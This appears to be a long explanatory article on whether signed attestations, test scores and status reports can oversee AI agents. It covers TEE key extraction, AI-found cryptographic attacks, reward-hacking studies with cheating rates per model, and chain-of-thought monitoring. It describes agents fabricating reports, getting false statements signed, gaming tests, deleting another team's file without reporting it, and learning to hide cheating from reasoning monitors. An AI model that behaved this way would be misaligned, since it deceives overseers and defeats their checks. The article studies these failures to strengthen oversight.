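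The prototype was slow and expensive because Amazon's TEE had no graphics processor. It cost \$5.80 to process 100,000 tokens (short pieces of text), against \$0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor, and ran about a hundred times slower. The researchers had to compress an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make it fit. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, while a less compressed version on the graphics processor scored 58.9%. Schnabl and colleagues expect TEEs that include graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to about five times.

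*Property attestation* generalises the idea by having the TEE sign a statement that a particular operation turned certain inputs into certain outputs. The operation may be a test, a round of further training or a conversation. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 graphics processor, with less than 11% overhead for common operations. Training programs read large datasets from disk in random order, so the system uses a hash that doesn't depend on the order. An owner could use a chain of such statements to show that a model came from an approved dataset, passed a named test and then took part in a given conversation, without publishing the weights or the data.

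How far a score carries over to later conduct is partly a question of statistics. Schnabl and colleagues used 500 prompts for each test. If a model misbehaves on a fraction *p* of prompts, its chance of getting through 500 independent ones without misbehaving is

$$(1-p)^{500}.$$

The chance of a clean result on 500 prompts is still 5% when *p* is 0.6%, so a model that passes could still misbehave about 60 times a day if it handled 10,000 similar requests daily. More test prompts would reduce the uncertainty. Different auditors can reasonably combine their results, because attestation lets them confirm that they all tested the same weights.

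The calculation also assumes that later requests resemble the test. Attestation holds the model constant, but not its inputs. The agent that copied records on Tuesday might have passed many tests that lacked whatever triggered the copying. A model that could recognise a test might also behave well only during the test.

The score may also belong to something other than the agent in use. The protocol lets an owner test a compressed model and serve the full one, with an attested statement that the compressed model was made from the full one. But compression can change behaviour, as the lower score on the general-knowledge test suggests. A test of the bare model also leaves out the system prompt, tools and saved notes that turn it into an agent. Nguyen and Husain changed what their agents did by editing prompts, without changing the model's weights.

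An auditor could test the whole agent and have the attestation cover every component. The result would apply more closely to the agent in use, but it would lapse each time the developer changed a prompt or added a tool. Jin and colleagues instead offer a proof that covers only the guardrail. It stays valid while the developer changes everything else, but it contains no evidence about how the rest of the agent behaves.

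## How secure the keys, chips and hard problems are

Attested filters, test scores and activity records all depend on a signature that only the right chip should be able to make. The signature is good evidence only if the agent cannot get false statements signed, nobody has tampered with the chip, and nobody can solve the mathematical problem that protects the key. A more capable agent threatens these three assumptions to very different degrees.

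### Signatures on request

Cryptographers define a secure signature scheme by a game. The attacker knows the public key and may ask the key's owner to sign any messages it likes. It must then produce a valid signature on some other message. If *Q* is the set of messages it asked about, the attacker wins with a message *m*\* and a signature *σ*\* such that

$$\text{Verify}(m^*, \sigma^*) = \text{valid} \quad \text{and} \quad m^* \notin Q.$$

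A scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning. Messages in *Q* don't count as forgeries, because the owner agreed to sign them. The definition therefore doesn't protect against an agent that may choose what the owner signs.

Suppose the company with the customer database keeps its signing key in a well-made chip and lets the agent request signatures on its daily reports. The agent copies records to a stranger, then requests a signature on "handled 40 refunds, no other activity". The chip signs this false report with a genuine signature, and the key never leaves the chip, so the agent needs no skill in cryptography.

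Keeping the key in hardware still has some value. An agent that can use a key but not copy it can no longer sign as soon as the company withdraws its access, whereas a copied key would keep working.

The better remedy is to have the signer write the statement from its own observations. A TPM does this when it quotes its own registers, but the caller still supplies one block of data, and the chip's signature is no evidence that this block is true. A payment service does something similar when it signs receipts for payments it has made. An agent could try to mislead such a signer, but that is harder than writing the statement it wants signed. For each key, an overseer can list who may request a signature and which parts of the statement the requester chooses.

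### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues) showed that hobbyists with physical access to a server and less than \$1,000 of equipment could extract secret keys from the TEEs of current Intel and AMD processors. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around \$170,000.

The researchers extracted keys from Intel machines with the status "UpToDate", the best an attestation can report, and could use them to sign false reports about any software. On AMD machines, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for graphics processors while running the work without TEE protection. Several attested systems for AI agents and models depend on this kind of hardware, including PAL\*M, which combines an Intel processor with an Nvidia one.

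Intel and AMD consider such attacks out of scope because they designed server TEEs for data centres whose operators provide the physical security. The security writer Bruce Schneier disagrees in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). He notes that the attack needs both physical access and a compromised operating-system kernel, but argues that these enclaves are supposed to withstand physical access.

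Which side is right depends on whom the customer wants to keep out. The vendors' position makes sense for a company that trusts its data centre and worries about malware. But many customers use TEEs so that they don't have to trust the operator, and Omega, the system for running agents on rented servers, has the same purpose. The operator has physical access and usually controls the kernel too, so the vendors have excluded these customers' main threat.

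Intel indicated that it could not fix the problem in existing processors with a microcode update, a patch to a processor's internal instructions. After the disclosure, some services that rely on TEEs began to check that a machine is in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only listed processors. These measures leave the chip unchanged and make the evidence depend on whoever guards the building. Chuang and colleagues expected physical attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

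An agent cannot attack a chip this way by reasoning better, because the attack requires physical access and the agent is software. A mediocre model with an accomplice in the data centre would be more dangerous here than a brilliant model without one. Capability matters indirectly, since a persuasive agent might talk a technician into helping, or pay one. The main defence is custody, meaning control over who can touch the machine, which a company can improve without knowing how capable its agents are.

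TEE.fail therefore changes little for a company that runs agents on its own locked servers. It matters much more to a regulator who wants proof of what a company is running, because that company controls physical access to the servers. One careless site can also harm others, since an attacker can use a key extracted from one Intel server to vouch for software running elsewhere. Intel can revoke the key's certificate, but only after learning that the key has been extracted.

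### What the mathematics has to withstand

Intel's attestation signatures use ECDSA, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, with the standard P-256 curve. AMD and Nvidia use a larger curve, P-384. TPMs usually sign with P-256 or with 2,048-bit RSA, an older scheme.

In ECDSA the private key is a number *d*, and the public key is a point *Q* on the curve, which the owner calculates from *d* and a published starting point *G*:

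$$Q = dG.$$

Calculating *Q* takes a fraction of a millisecond. On an ordinary computer, the best publicly known way to recover *d* from *Q* on P-256 takes about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, or about 11 trillion years at a billion billion steps a second. A large quantum computer could do it quickly, but nobody has built one. *Post-quantum* cryptography is meant to counter that threat by relying on problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

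No one has proved that ordinary computers can't use a faster method. Such a proof would also settle the open question of whether P equals NP. Confidence in the scheme comes from decades of failed attempts to break it, so that confidence depends on how skilled the people who tried were.

Deriving a manufacturer's private key from its public key takes only computation, so an agent could attempt it without physical access to a chip. Anyone can download the public key. Someone who derived the private key could issue certificates for chips that don't exist, and revoking the certificates of individual chips would not help.

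### What AI broke in 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. HAWK had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. The model needed about 60 hours and \$100,000 of computing, with occasional guidance from a researcher who did not specialize in the field. For the smallest version of HAWK, the number of steps needed to recover a key fell from an estimated 2<sup>64</sup> to 2<sup>38</sup>, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack, but they would need keys twice as long to restore the intended security.

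HAWK's designers then withdrew it from the standardisation process. One of them, Leo Ducas, explains in Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* that a secure version would be too inefficient to compete. He adds that earlier attacks had come very close, and that a human reached results similar to the model's later the same week. HAWK was only a candidate, so no deployed attestation signature is affected.

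Mythos Preview also sped up the best attacks of their kind on a weakened form of AES-128, the standard cipher for encrypting data, by a factor of 200 to 800. The weakened form has seven rounds of scrambling instead of the full ten. The attack also requires the encryption of 2<sup>105</sup> messages chosen by the attacker, which is more than anyone could collect. Servers use AES to encrypt a TEE's memory, not to sign attestation reports, and the TEE.fail researchers extracted keys from such memory without any mathematical advance against the cipher. The model found the AES result in a week, but two researchers at Anthropic took nearly a month to satisfy themselves that it was correct. Defenders may face the same delay when a result affects a system in use.

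Claims also spread on social media in November that AI had broken RSA, which some TPMs use to sign their quotes. Those claims were false, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*.

The refutation of the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* was a larger upset for theory. The hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. It held that the time needed grows at least as fast as 2<sup>*δn*</sup> for some fixed positive *δ*. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI found an algorithm that takes 2<sup>*o*(*n*)</sup> time, where the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of *n*.

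Anyone can translate forging a signature into a 3-SAT problem, but *n* then counts the variables in the translation, which far outnumber the bits in the key. Reversing the hash function SHA-256 takes tens of thousands of variables. Suppose, for illustration, that the new exponent were *n*/log<sub>2</sub> *n*. With 50,000 variables, the algorithm would take about 2<sup>3,200</sup> steps, while plain guessing takes about 2<sup>256</sup>. RSA has also stayed in use for decades despite factoring methods that take less than exponential time, and its users responded with longer keys. The refutation does not by itself break any deployed attestation signature, but it removes a reason to expect that hard problems must stay as hard as they look.

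### Lattices and the undisclosed weaknesses

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack on *structured lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions with extra algebraic structure that makes them efficient to use. ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard and so a natural replacement for today's attestation signatures, relies on these lattices. Ryan (2026) reports in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* that some systems already use ML-DSA to sign software and certificates.

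A group of 21 cryptographers assessed the result in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The running time is roughly

$$n^{\,\text{poly}(k)\,\log n},$$

where *n* is the size of each structured component, *k* is the number of components, and poly(*k*) is some power of *k*. The attack gains on earlier ones as *n* grows. ML-DSA keeps *n* at 256 and gets more security by raising *k*, so the improvement does little against the versions people use. Even the smallest version would take more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations to break, far more than attacks that researchers already knew. CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon. It also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis and need no quantum computer. It describes their running time as "slightly subexponential", which is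 a statement about very large sizes and not about the cost of breaking ML-DSA.

Quantum computing theorist Scott Aaronson was more pessimistic at first. Just before the paper came out, he wrote in *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) that these lattice problems "can no longer be considered quantumly hard" and that impractical algorithms very often improve, though he saw no imminent danger to current encryption. After reading the paper, he added an update, which *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026) quotes. The computation required also grows exponentially with a power of *k*, so the practical effect might depend strongly on whether someone can reduce that growth.

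Aaronson had also heard rumours of worse discoveries, which he could neither confirm nor dismiss. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, were unrelated to the lattice papers and did not weaken NIST's post-quantum standards. They did not name the affected algorithms.

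US agencies had warned of the discoveries three days earlier. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), the National Security Agency called them a significant threat in its own notice, but said in a joint statement with two other bodies that it had found no immediate and widespread threat.

The public therefore cannot tell whether deployed attestation signatures are affected. The strongest hint comes from Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), published the day after the warning. From 15 March 2027, Chrome will stop trusting website certificates if the issuing authority signs with ECDSA on P-256, the curve Intel uses for attestation. Google's only stated reason is "increased urgency", and a precaution doesn't prove that the curve is weak. But anyone who relies on Intel's attestation, or on a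 TPM that signs with P-256, should find out how soon the manufacturer can replace it.

The undisclosed weaknesses are a particular problem for the companies that know of them, because the agent they oversee may be one of the unreleased models that found a better attack. Overseers usually judge a signature scheme by the attacks that outsiders have published, which would understate the risk from such a model. They would have to choose signatures that withstand what that model can do, which is one reason to test a model's skill at cryptanalysis before relying on signatures to control it.

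### A tag that no computer can forge

Some guarantees don't depend on any problem being hard. Suppose that a prover and a verifier share two secret random numbers, *a* and *b*, each between 0 and *p* − 1, where *p* is a prime number. To authenticate a message *m*, also a number in that range, the prover attaches the tag

$$t = a \cdot m + b \bmod p.$$

"Mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. The verifier repeats the calculation and accepts the message if the tag matches.

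Take *p* = 7, *a* = 3 and *b* = 4, and let the message 2 mean "paused" and 5 mean "healthy". The tag for "paused" is 3 × 2 + 4 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3. An agent that sees this tag, but doesn't know the key, wants to send "healthy" instead. Seven keys fit what it has seen:

| *a* | *b* | Tag for "paused" (2) | Tag for "healthy" (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
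| 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

The keys are equally likely, and each gives a different tag for "healthy", so the agent has at best a one in seven chance of guessing the right tag.

The same holds for any prime. If *t* is the tag the agent has seen and *t*′ is the one it needs for another message *m*′, subtracting the two equations gives

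$$t' = t + a(m' - m) \bmod p.$$

The tag *t* reveals nothing about *a*, because for every value of *a* exactly one value of *b* would have produced it. All *p* values of *t*′ therefore remain equally likely, and a forgery succeeds with probability 1/*p*. With *p* = 2<sup>127</sup> − 1, that is about one in 1.7 × 10<sup>38</sup>. More computing power doesn't improve those odds, and the proof would hold even if every hardness assumption in cryptography were false.

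Each key is secure for only one message, because two tags made with the same key give two equations in two unknowns, which anyone can solve. In the example, the tags 3 and 5 for the messages 2 and 5 give 3*a* = 2, so *a* = 3 and *b* = 4. An agent that sends a heartbeat every 150 seconds would use 210,240 keys a year. At 32 bytes each, they take up less than 7 megabytes, so storing them is not a problem.

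Secrecy is a bigger problem. An agent that can read *a* and *b* can compute the tag for "healthy" as easily as the prover can, and an agent that may request tags for messages of its choice doesn't need to read *a* and *b* at all. The verifier holds the same numbers, so a thief could steal them from either machine. The verifier could also have made any tag itself, so a tag can't convince a third party. Someone also has to deliver the keys safely, and if the two machines exchange them over an ordinary encrypted connection, the security of the tags depends on hard problems again.

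A signed proof fails if any of its three assumptions fails, so its chance of failure is at most the sum of their separate chances of failure. Suppose an overseer puts the chance that the agent can get false statements signed at 5%, that someone has tampered with the chip at 1%, and that someone can break the mathematics at 0.1%. The total is at most 6.1%. A perfect tag would remove only the 0.1%, lowering the limit to 6%. An overseer with these estimates should review the agent's permissions before changing the algorithm.

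### Hash-based signatures

A *hash-based signature* gives up the perfect guarantee but lets anyone check it with a public key. To sign one bit, the signer first picks two secret random values, *x*<sub>0</sub> and *x*<sub>1</sub>, and publishes their hashes, *H*(*x*<sub>0</sub>) and *H*(*x*<sub>1</sub>). The signer then reveals *x*<sub>0</sub> to sign a 0 or *x*<sub>1</sub> to sign a 1, and anyone can hash the revealed value and compare the result with the published hash. For a longer message, the signer computes its 256-bit fingerprint and signs each bit with a separate pair. To forge a signature on a message with a different fingerprint, an attacker would need at least one value that the signer kept secret, and would have to reverse the hash to find it.

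This key, too, works only once, because signing a second message would reveal more of the secret values. The usual solution is a tree of hashes. With 1,024 one-time keys at the bottom, the signer hashes them in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and after ten levels has a single value to publish. Each signature includes the ten hashes that link its one-time key to that published value.

NIST standardised a scheme from this family, SLH-DSA, in 2024. Its shortest signatures take 7,856 bytes, against 64 for ECDSA on P-256. The size matters for a web server with millions of visitors, but an agent that signs 576 heartbeats a day would send only about 4.5 megabytes of signatures.

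Hash-based signatures suit attestation particularly well because attestation already relies on hashes. A TPM's registers are chains of hashes, so if the hash function failed badly enough, the quote would be worthless no matter which scheme signed it. A hash-based signature therefore adds almost no new mathematical assumption, while ECDSA and ML-DSA each add one. Anthropic's July work included attacks on SHA-1, an older hash function that engineers were already abandoning, but the gains were less than tenfold.

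They would also survive a scenario that worries some cryptographers. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, who thought there "could not be a better time" for AI to become good at breaking ciphers, because the world was already choosing replacements. He made an exception for two cases: AI undermines all the hard problems, or we live in "Minicrypt", a hypothetical world where one-way functions such as hashes exist but public-key encryption is impossible. One-way functions are enough to build secure signatures, so an overseer in Minicrypt could still check a signed measurement, though websites would be in serious trouble because they rely on public-key encryption.

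### Algorithms that can be replaced

CIRG recommends hybrids, which combine schemes based on different mathematics, and systems in which engineers can replace a scheme quickly. A hybrid quote might carry both an ECDSA signature and a hash-based one, and the verifier has to require both. If it accepts either, a forger can attack the weaker scheme, and the second signature has made the system less secure. Similarly, after a replacement, a verifier that still accepts the old algorithm to support old machines also accepts forgeries made with it.

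Chips are harder to change than software. A manufacturer installs an attestation key and its certificate at the factory, and some chips can sign with only the algorithms built into them. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reported that the National Security Agency's December advice includes identifying equipment that its owners cannot patch. An overseer who buys servers now may depend on their signature scheme for years, so it is best to ask about replacement before buying. But Ryan wrote of the lattice results that rushing to change keys and making a mistake was a greater risk than the attack itself.

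How urgent the change is depends on how long the evidence has to last. A heartbeat is needed for only minutes, so breaking its signature scheme next year would not help anyone fool an overseer today. An investigator may still need to rely on a 2026 activity record in 2030, and by then anyone able to forge the old signatures could produce a false record with a 2026 date. An overseer can guard against this by regularly depositing a hash of all new records with several outside parties, because a record invented later would not match the hash they hold.

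## Tests and status reports as targets of optimisation

A genuine signature on a test result or status report doesn't show that the agent did the reported work. If developers reward an agent for passing tests and reporting success, training strengthens any behaviour that produces those passes and reports, including fabrication. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the agent has no plan to deceive.

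### How training selects for fabrication

Developers train many agents partly by *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. Suppose the company with the customer database trains its refund agent this way. After each batch of refunds, the agent must submit a table matching every payment to a request, and a program checks the table. An honest table passes this health test 90% of the time, because real records contain errors that the agent can't always resolve. A fabricated table passes 99% of the time, because its invented figures nearly always add up.

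A pass earns one point and a failure earns nothing, so fabrication has an average advantage of 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09 points. In a simple model of training, each step multiplies the odds of fabrication by *e*<sup>0.09</sup>, or about 1.09. If the agent starts out fabricating once for every 1,000 honest attempts, the odds after *n* steps are

$$\frac{1}{1000} \times e^{0.09n}.$$

| Training steps | Odds of fabrication | Share of work fabricated | Pass rate |
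|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | 90% |
| 50 | 1 to 11 | 8% | 91% |
| 77 | About even | 51% | 95% |
| 100 | 8 to 1 | 89% | 98% |

A developer who watched only the pass rate would see steady improvement while the share of honest work fell from 99.9% to 11%. In this example, each pass makes fabrication slightly more probable, because its likelihood ratio is 0.99/0.90, or 1.1.

Real training is noisier than this, and it cannot reinforce fabrication in an agent that never fabricates. But OpenAI has seen the same pattern in practice. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al.) describes two shortcuts that an advanced model found while OpenAI was training it on coding tasks. Both spread to nearly every training environment, and their use dropped quickly once the researchers fixed the flaws that allowed them. In a separate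 experiment, the researchers deliberately left a known shortcut open, and the share of solutions using it rose steadily during training.

### How much fabrication an overseer has to catch

Suppose that the company inspects the tables that pass, and that a fabrication it catches earns nothing. If it catches a share *c* of them, fabrication earns 0.99(1 − *c*) on average. Honest work then has the advantage when

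$$0.99(1-c) < 0.90, \quad \text{or} \quad c > 1 - \frac{0.90}{0.99} \approx 9.1\%.$$

At a catch rate of 20%, the odds of fabrication fall by about a tenth at each step. At 5% they still grow, but fabrication takes about 171 steps instead of 77 to become as common as honest work.

The threshold rises above 9% as the honest work gets harder. The company has to catch 70% of fabrications if honest work passes 30% of the time, and 90% if it passes 10% of the time. Deducting a point for each caught fabrication, instead of withholding one, would halve these thresholds.

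An average catch rate can also mislead. Suppose the agent has two equally common ways of fabricating, and the inspectors catch every instance of one and none of the other. The average is 50%, far above the threshold, but the odds of the uncaught way still grow by a factor of *e*<sup>0.09</sup> at each step. They start at 1 to 2,000 and reach about 4 to 1 after 100 steps. Baker and colleagues raise a similar worry about their own practice of fixing only the flaws their monitor found, although they had seen no evidence of the effect.

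Catching a fabrication may also do little good if other agents can still see it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 agents running on six leading models. When the researchers told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they saw any teammate's work. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. These agents picked up the behaviour from what they read while working, without further training, so an overseer who catches a fabrication should also remove it from any record that other agents use.

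### Measured rates

Two studies from May 2026 tested whether reinforcement learning makes real models game their tasks more. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, an agent must complete a set of written tasks, but one task file is empty, and the researchers record whether it reports the gap or invents an answer. In another, a sales agent can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Every leading model they tested gamed its task some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so most often and the two Claude models least.

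They then compared four pairs of openly available models, each pair being a model before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. Gaming rose in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in coding settings (301%) than elsewhere (43%), which makes sense because developers train reasoning models heavily on code. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, since some of the models couldn't get far enough in the harder settings to game them before this training.

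*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on longer tasks such as cleaning data and searching logs. A program the agents couldn't access recalculated the correct answers, and a second check searched the activity logs for six categories of shortcut. Thaman scored correctness and shortcuts separately because an agent can reach a correct answer by a forbidden method. The rate of shortcuts ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's basic design and initial training but relies much less on reinforcement learning, had a rate of 0.6%. The two models' later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause.

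Thaman also made harder versions of the tasks, which kept the same shortcuts but raised the number of actions typically needed to do the work honestly from 12 to 23. The rate rose for all 13 models. It reached 22.3% for R1-Zero, and the two models that had been at 0% rose to 1.8% and 1.2%, though either of those small rises could be chance on its own. This is consistent with the refund example, because a harder task lowers the honest pass rate and so increases the gain from fabrication. A clean record on easy tests is therefore poor evidence of how an agent will behave on difficult work.

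Most of the models in both studies are now old. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, covers 20 models, including the newest, and gives the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports the full range:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
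|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

In one of the scenarios, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of files. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report. The margins of error are wide enough that the position of Opus 5.5 relative to its neighbours in the table is uncertain (its range is 1.2% to 7.8%), but they could not explain the gap between the top and the bottom. Some models also notice when they are being tested, which may make their scores look better than they should. Even so, models differ by a factor of nearly eighty in how often they cheat, and an overseer who treats a passed test as equally good evidence from any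 model ignores that difference.

### Telling an agent not to cheat

The cheapest response is to instruct the agent not to cheat. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, tried several instructions in June 2025 on a task where cheating was already common. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reproduces the results:

| Added instruction | Runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
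| Use only methods that the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Avoid shortcuts, because the work will support research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

The differences between the rows may be noise. A rate of 95% could come from as few as 20 runs, in which case the gap between 80% and 70% would be two runs. We therefore can't conclude that asking for the intended method makes cheating worse, but none of these requests came close to stopping the cheating.

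Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues got better results with more specific instructions. When they told the models not to use the particular shortcut available in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose rate was already low. In the sales setting, gaming dropped nearly to zero. They point out that a developer in real use wouldn't know all the possible shortcuts and so couldn't write such precise instructions.

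The researchers also gave models an acceptable way to decline an impossible task. When allowed to skip the item with the missing description, every model invented an answer less than 3% of the time, except Grok, which did so 7% of the time. The option helped much less in the coding settings. Overall, for models from companies other than OpenAI and xAI, it either had no effect on gaming or slightly increased it. The option is still easy to offer, and it removes one avoidable cause of false reports, because an agent with an impossible task cannot honestly pass a health test that accepts only "done".

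### Overstated success

A status report is even easier to fabricate than a test result, because often nobody checks it. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce searched transcripts of real coding sessions for cases where agents overstated their success or weakened the monitoring and review of their work. Rogero reports that Transluce found high rates of both, and that nearly 2% of the sessions contained severe cases, meaning flagrant or highly consequential ones. At that rate, a company with 500 similar sessions a day would have about ten with severe cases. Because the sessions came from ordinary use, artificial test conditions cannot explain the result.

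An overseer could ask the agent directly whether it broke any rules. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes trying this after tests of hacking skill. An AI monitor, which the institute had checked against known examples, found that every model had tried to go outside the limits of its task at least some of the time. When asked, the models did not reliably acknowledge these attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. Some of the answers may reflect a misunderstanding of the rules, and the institute uses the word "cheating" without implying an intent to deceive. The cause matters less to an overseer than the result. If misbehaving agents answer "no" half the time and healthy agents always do, a "no" has a likelihood ratio of 0.5, about as informative as the weak content filter whose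 use Jin and colleagues attested.

Logs kept by someone other than the agent are better evidence. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased its traces, so routine monitoring could have caught all 25 incidents. But an incident that left no trace would be unlikely to appear on such a list.

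### Do more capable models cheat more?

Studies disagree about whether cheating becomes more common as models improve. For *ImpossibleBench* (2025), researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered coding benchmarks to make them impossible to pass without cheating. According to NIST, some leading models cheated in most cases, and the more capable ones generally cheated more. Rogero notes that the Claude models were an exception. A study by the coding-tool company Cursor also found that more capable models generally cheated more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. *SpecBench* (2026), which tests agents on long coding projects, found less cheating overall from more capable models. UK AISI found no clear trend.

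The refund example suggests how all of these could be right. A more capable model succeeds at honest work more often, so it has less to gain from fabrication. It also finds more shortcuts, and inspectors may catch fewer of them. Honest work always fails on *ImpossibleBench*, so being better at it doesn't help there, and the benchmark should tend to make capable models look worse than tests with honest solutions do. This doesn't explain why particular companies' models are exceptions. UK AISI's suggestion that the details of each model's training matter a great deal fits those exceptions better.

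Gray Swan's figures also suggest that training affects how often a model cheats. Some of the most capable models have the lowest rates, but so do some of their smaller relatives, and Grok 4.7 is near the bottom. In June 2026 METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tried on the same set of software tasks. By December its successor, GPT-6.2 Sol, cheated in only 1.1% of Gray Swan's runs. The tests were different, so the results don't measure an improvement, but they are a reason not to assume each generation will cheat more than the last.

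There is more agreement that cheating becomes more sophisticated. Rogero traces a progression from accidental exploits, such as the boat that circled a lagoon, to deliberate, multi-step efforts. More sophisticated cheating can undermine a health test even if agents don't try to cheat more often. If better concealment cut the catch rate in the refund example from 20% to 5%, each training step would increase fabrication instead of reducing it.

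### Written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. An overseer can have a second model read it for signs of misbehaviour. This works when the model uses the written reasoning to reach its answer, because if it needs to write down its steps to plan a shortcut, the plan will appear in the text.

Baker and colleagues measured how much reading the agent's reasoning improves monitoring. They could find uses of the two widespread shortcuts afterwards with a simple text search, so they knew which instances their monitors had missed. A monitor that saw only the agent's actions and outputs caught 60% of the instances, and one that also read the reasoning caught 95%. A clean result therefore has a likelihood ratio of at best 0.40 without the reasoning and 0.05 with it. The monitor was GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one it was checking,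 which is encouraging for anyone overseeing a model more capable than any they trust.

Other shortcuts may be harder to spot by reading a model's reasoning. Among the models whose reasoning Thaman could read, 72% of the episodes with a shortcut included an explicit justification, often that it was an efficient way to finish. A monitor looking for such statements would miss the other 28%. UK AISI found that models often wrote nothing about the forbidden action, and that Claude Opus 4.7 seldom wrote any reasoning at that point.

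Baker and colleagues penalised a model in training whenever its reasoning revealed cheating. With enough of this training, the reasoning came to look innocent while much of the cheating continued. On a task where honest work passes 30% of the time, an overseer needs to catch 70% of fabrications. The action monitor's 60% would fall short and the reasoning monitor's 95% would be enough, but penalising the model for what the reasoning monitor catches makes that monitor less effective. Developers can avoid most of this problem by using what they read in the reasoning to repair the tasks and leaving it out of the score.

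Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, called written reasoning a promising but possibly fragile source of evidence, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) still offered some reassurance, since a model that can't control its reasoning can't easily disguise it. The outlook had worsened by November. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined how well models can solve problems without writing their reasoning down and how well they can control what they write. Different parts of development can increase each ability, and the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, though they call both measures imperfect. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill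 and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, tracked the properties that make agents easy to monitor and found many of them weakening, some faster than they had expected.

The decline may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. No monitor takes part, so the model gets no direct practice at fooling one. The method improved all three test models, whose reasoning had become less useful to monitors. It is not known whether it would work on a leading model, and a model might learn to satisfy the measure of informativeness in some unintended way.

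### Tests that are harder to game

Repairing the test addresses the cause of the problem, because it lowers fabrication's 99% pass rate. Thaman compared ordinary test environments with hardened ones, which gave agents access to fewer files, protected the scoring system, and verified each step. Hardening cut the rate of shortcuts from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% to 82.8%). The ordinary environments copied common practice, so many existing tests could probably improve as much. Thaman expects smaller gains as models find subtler shortcuts.

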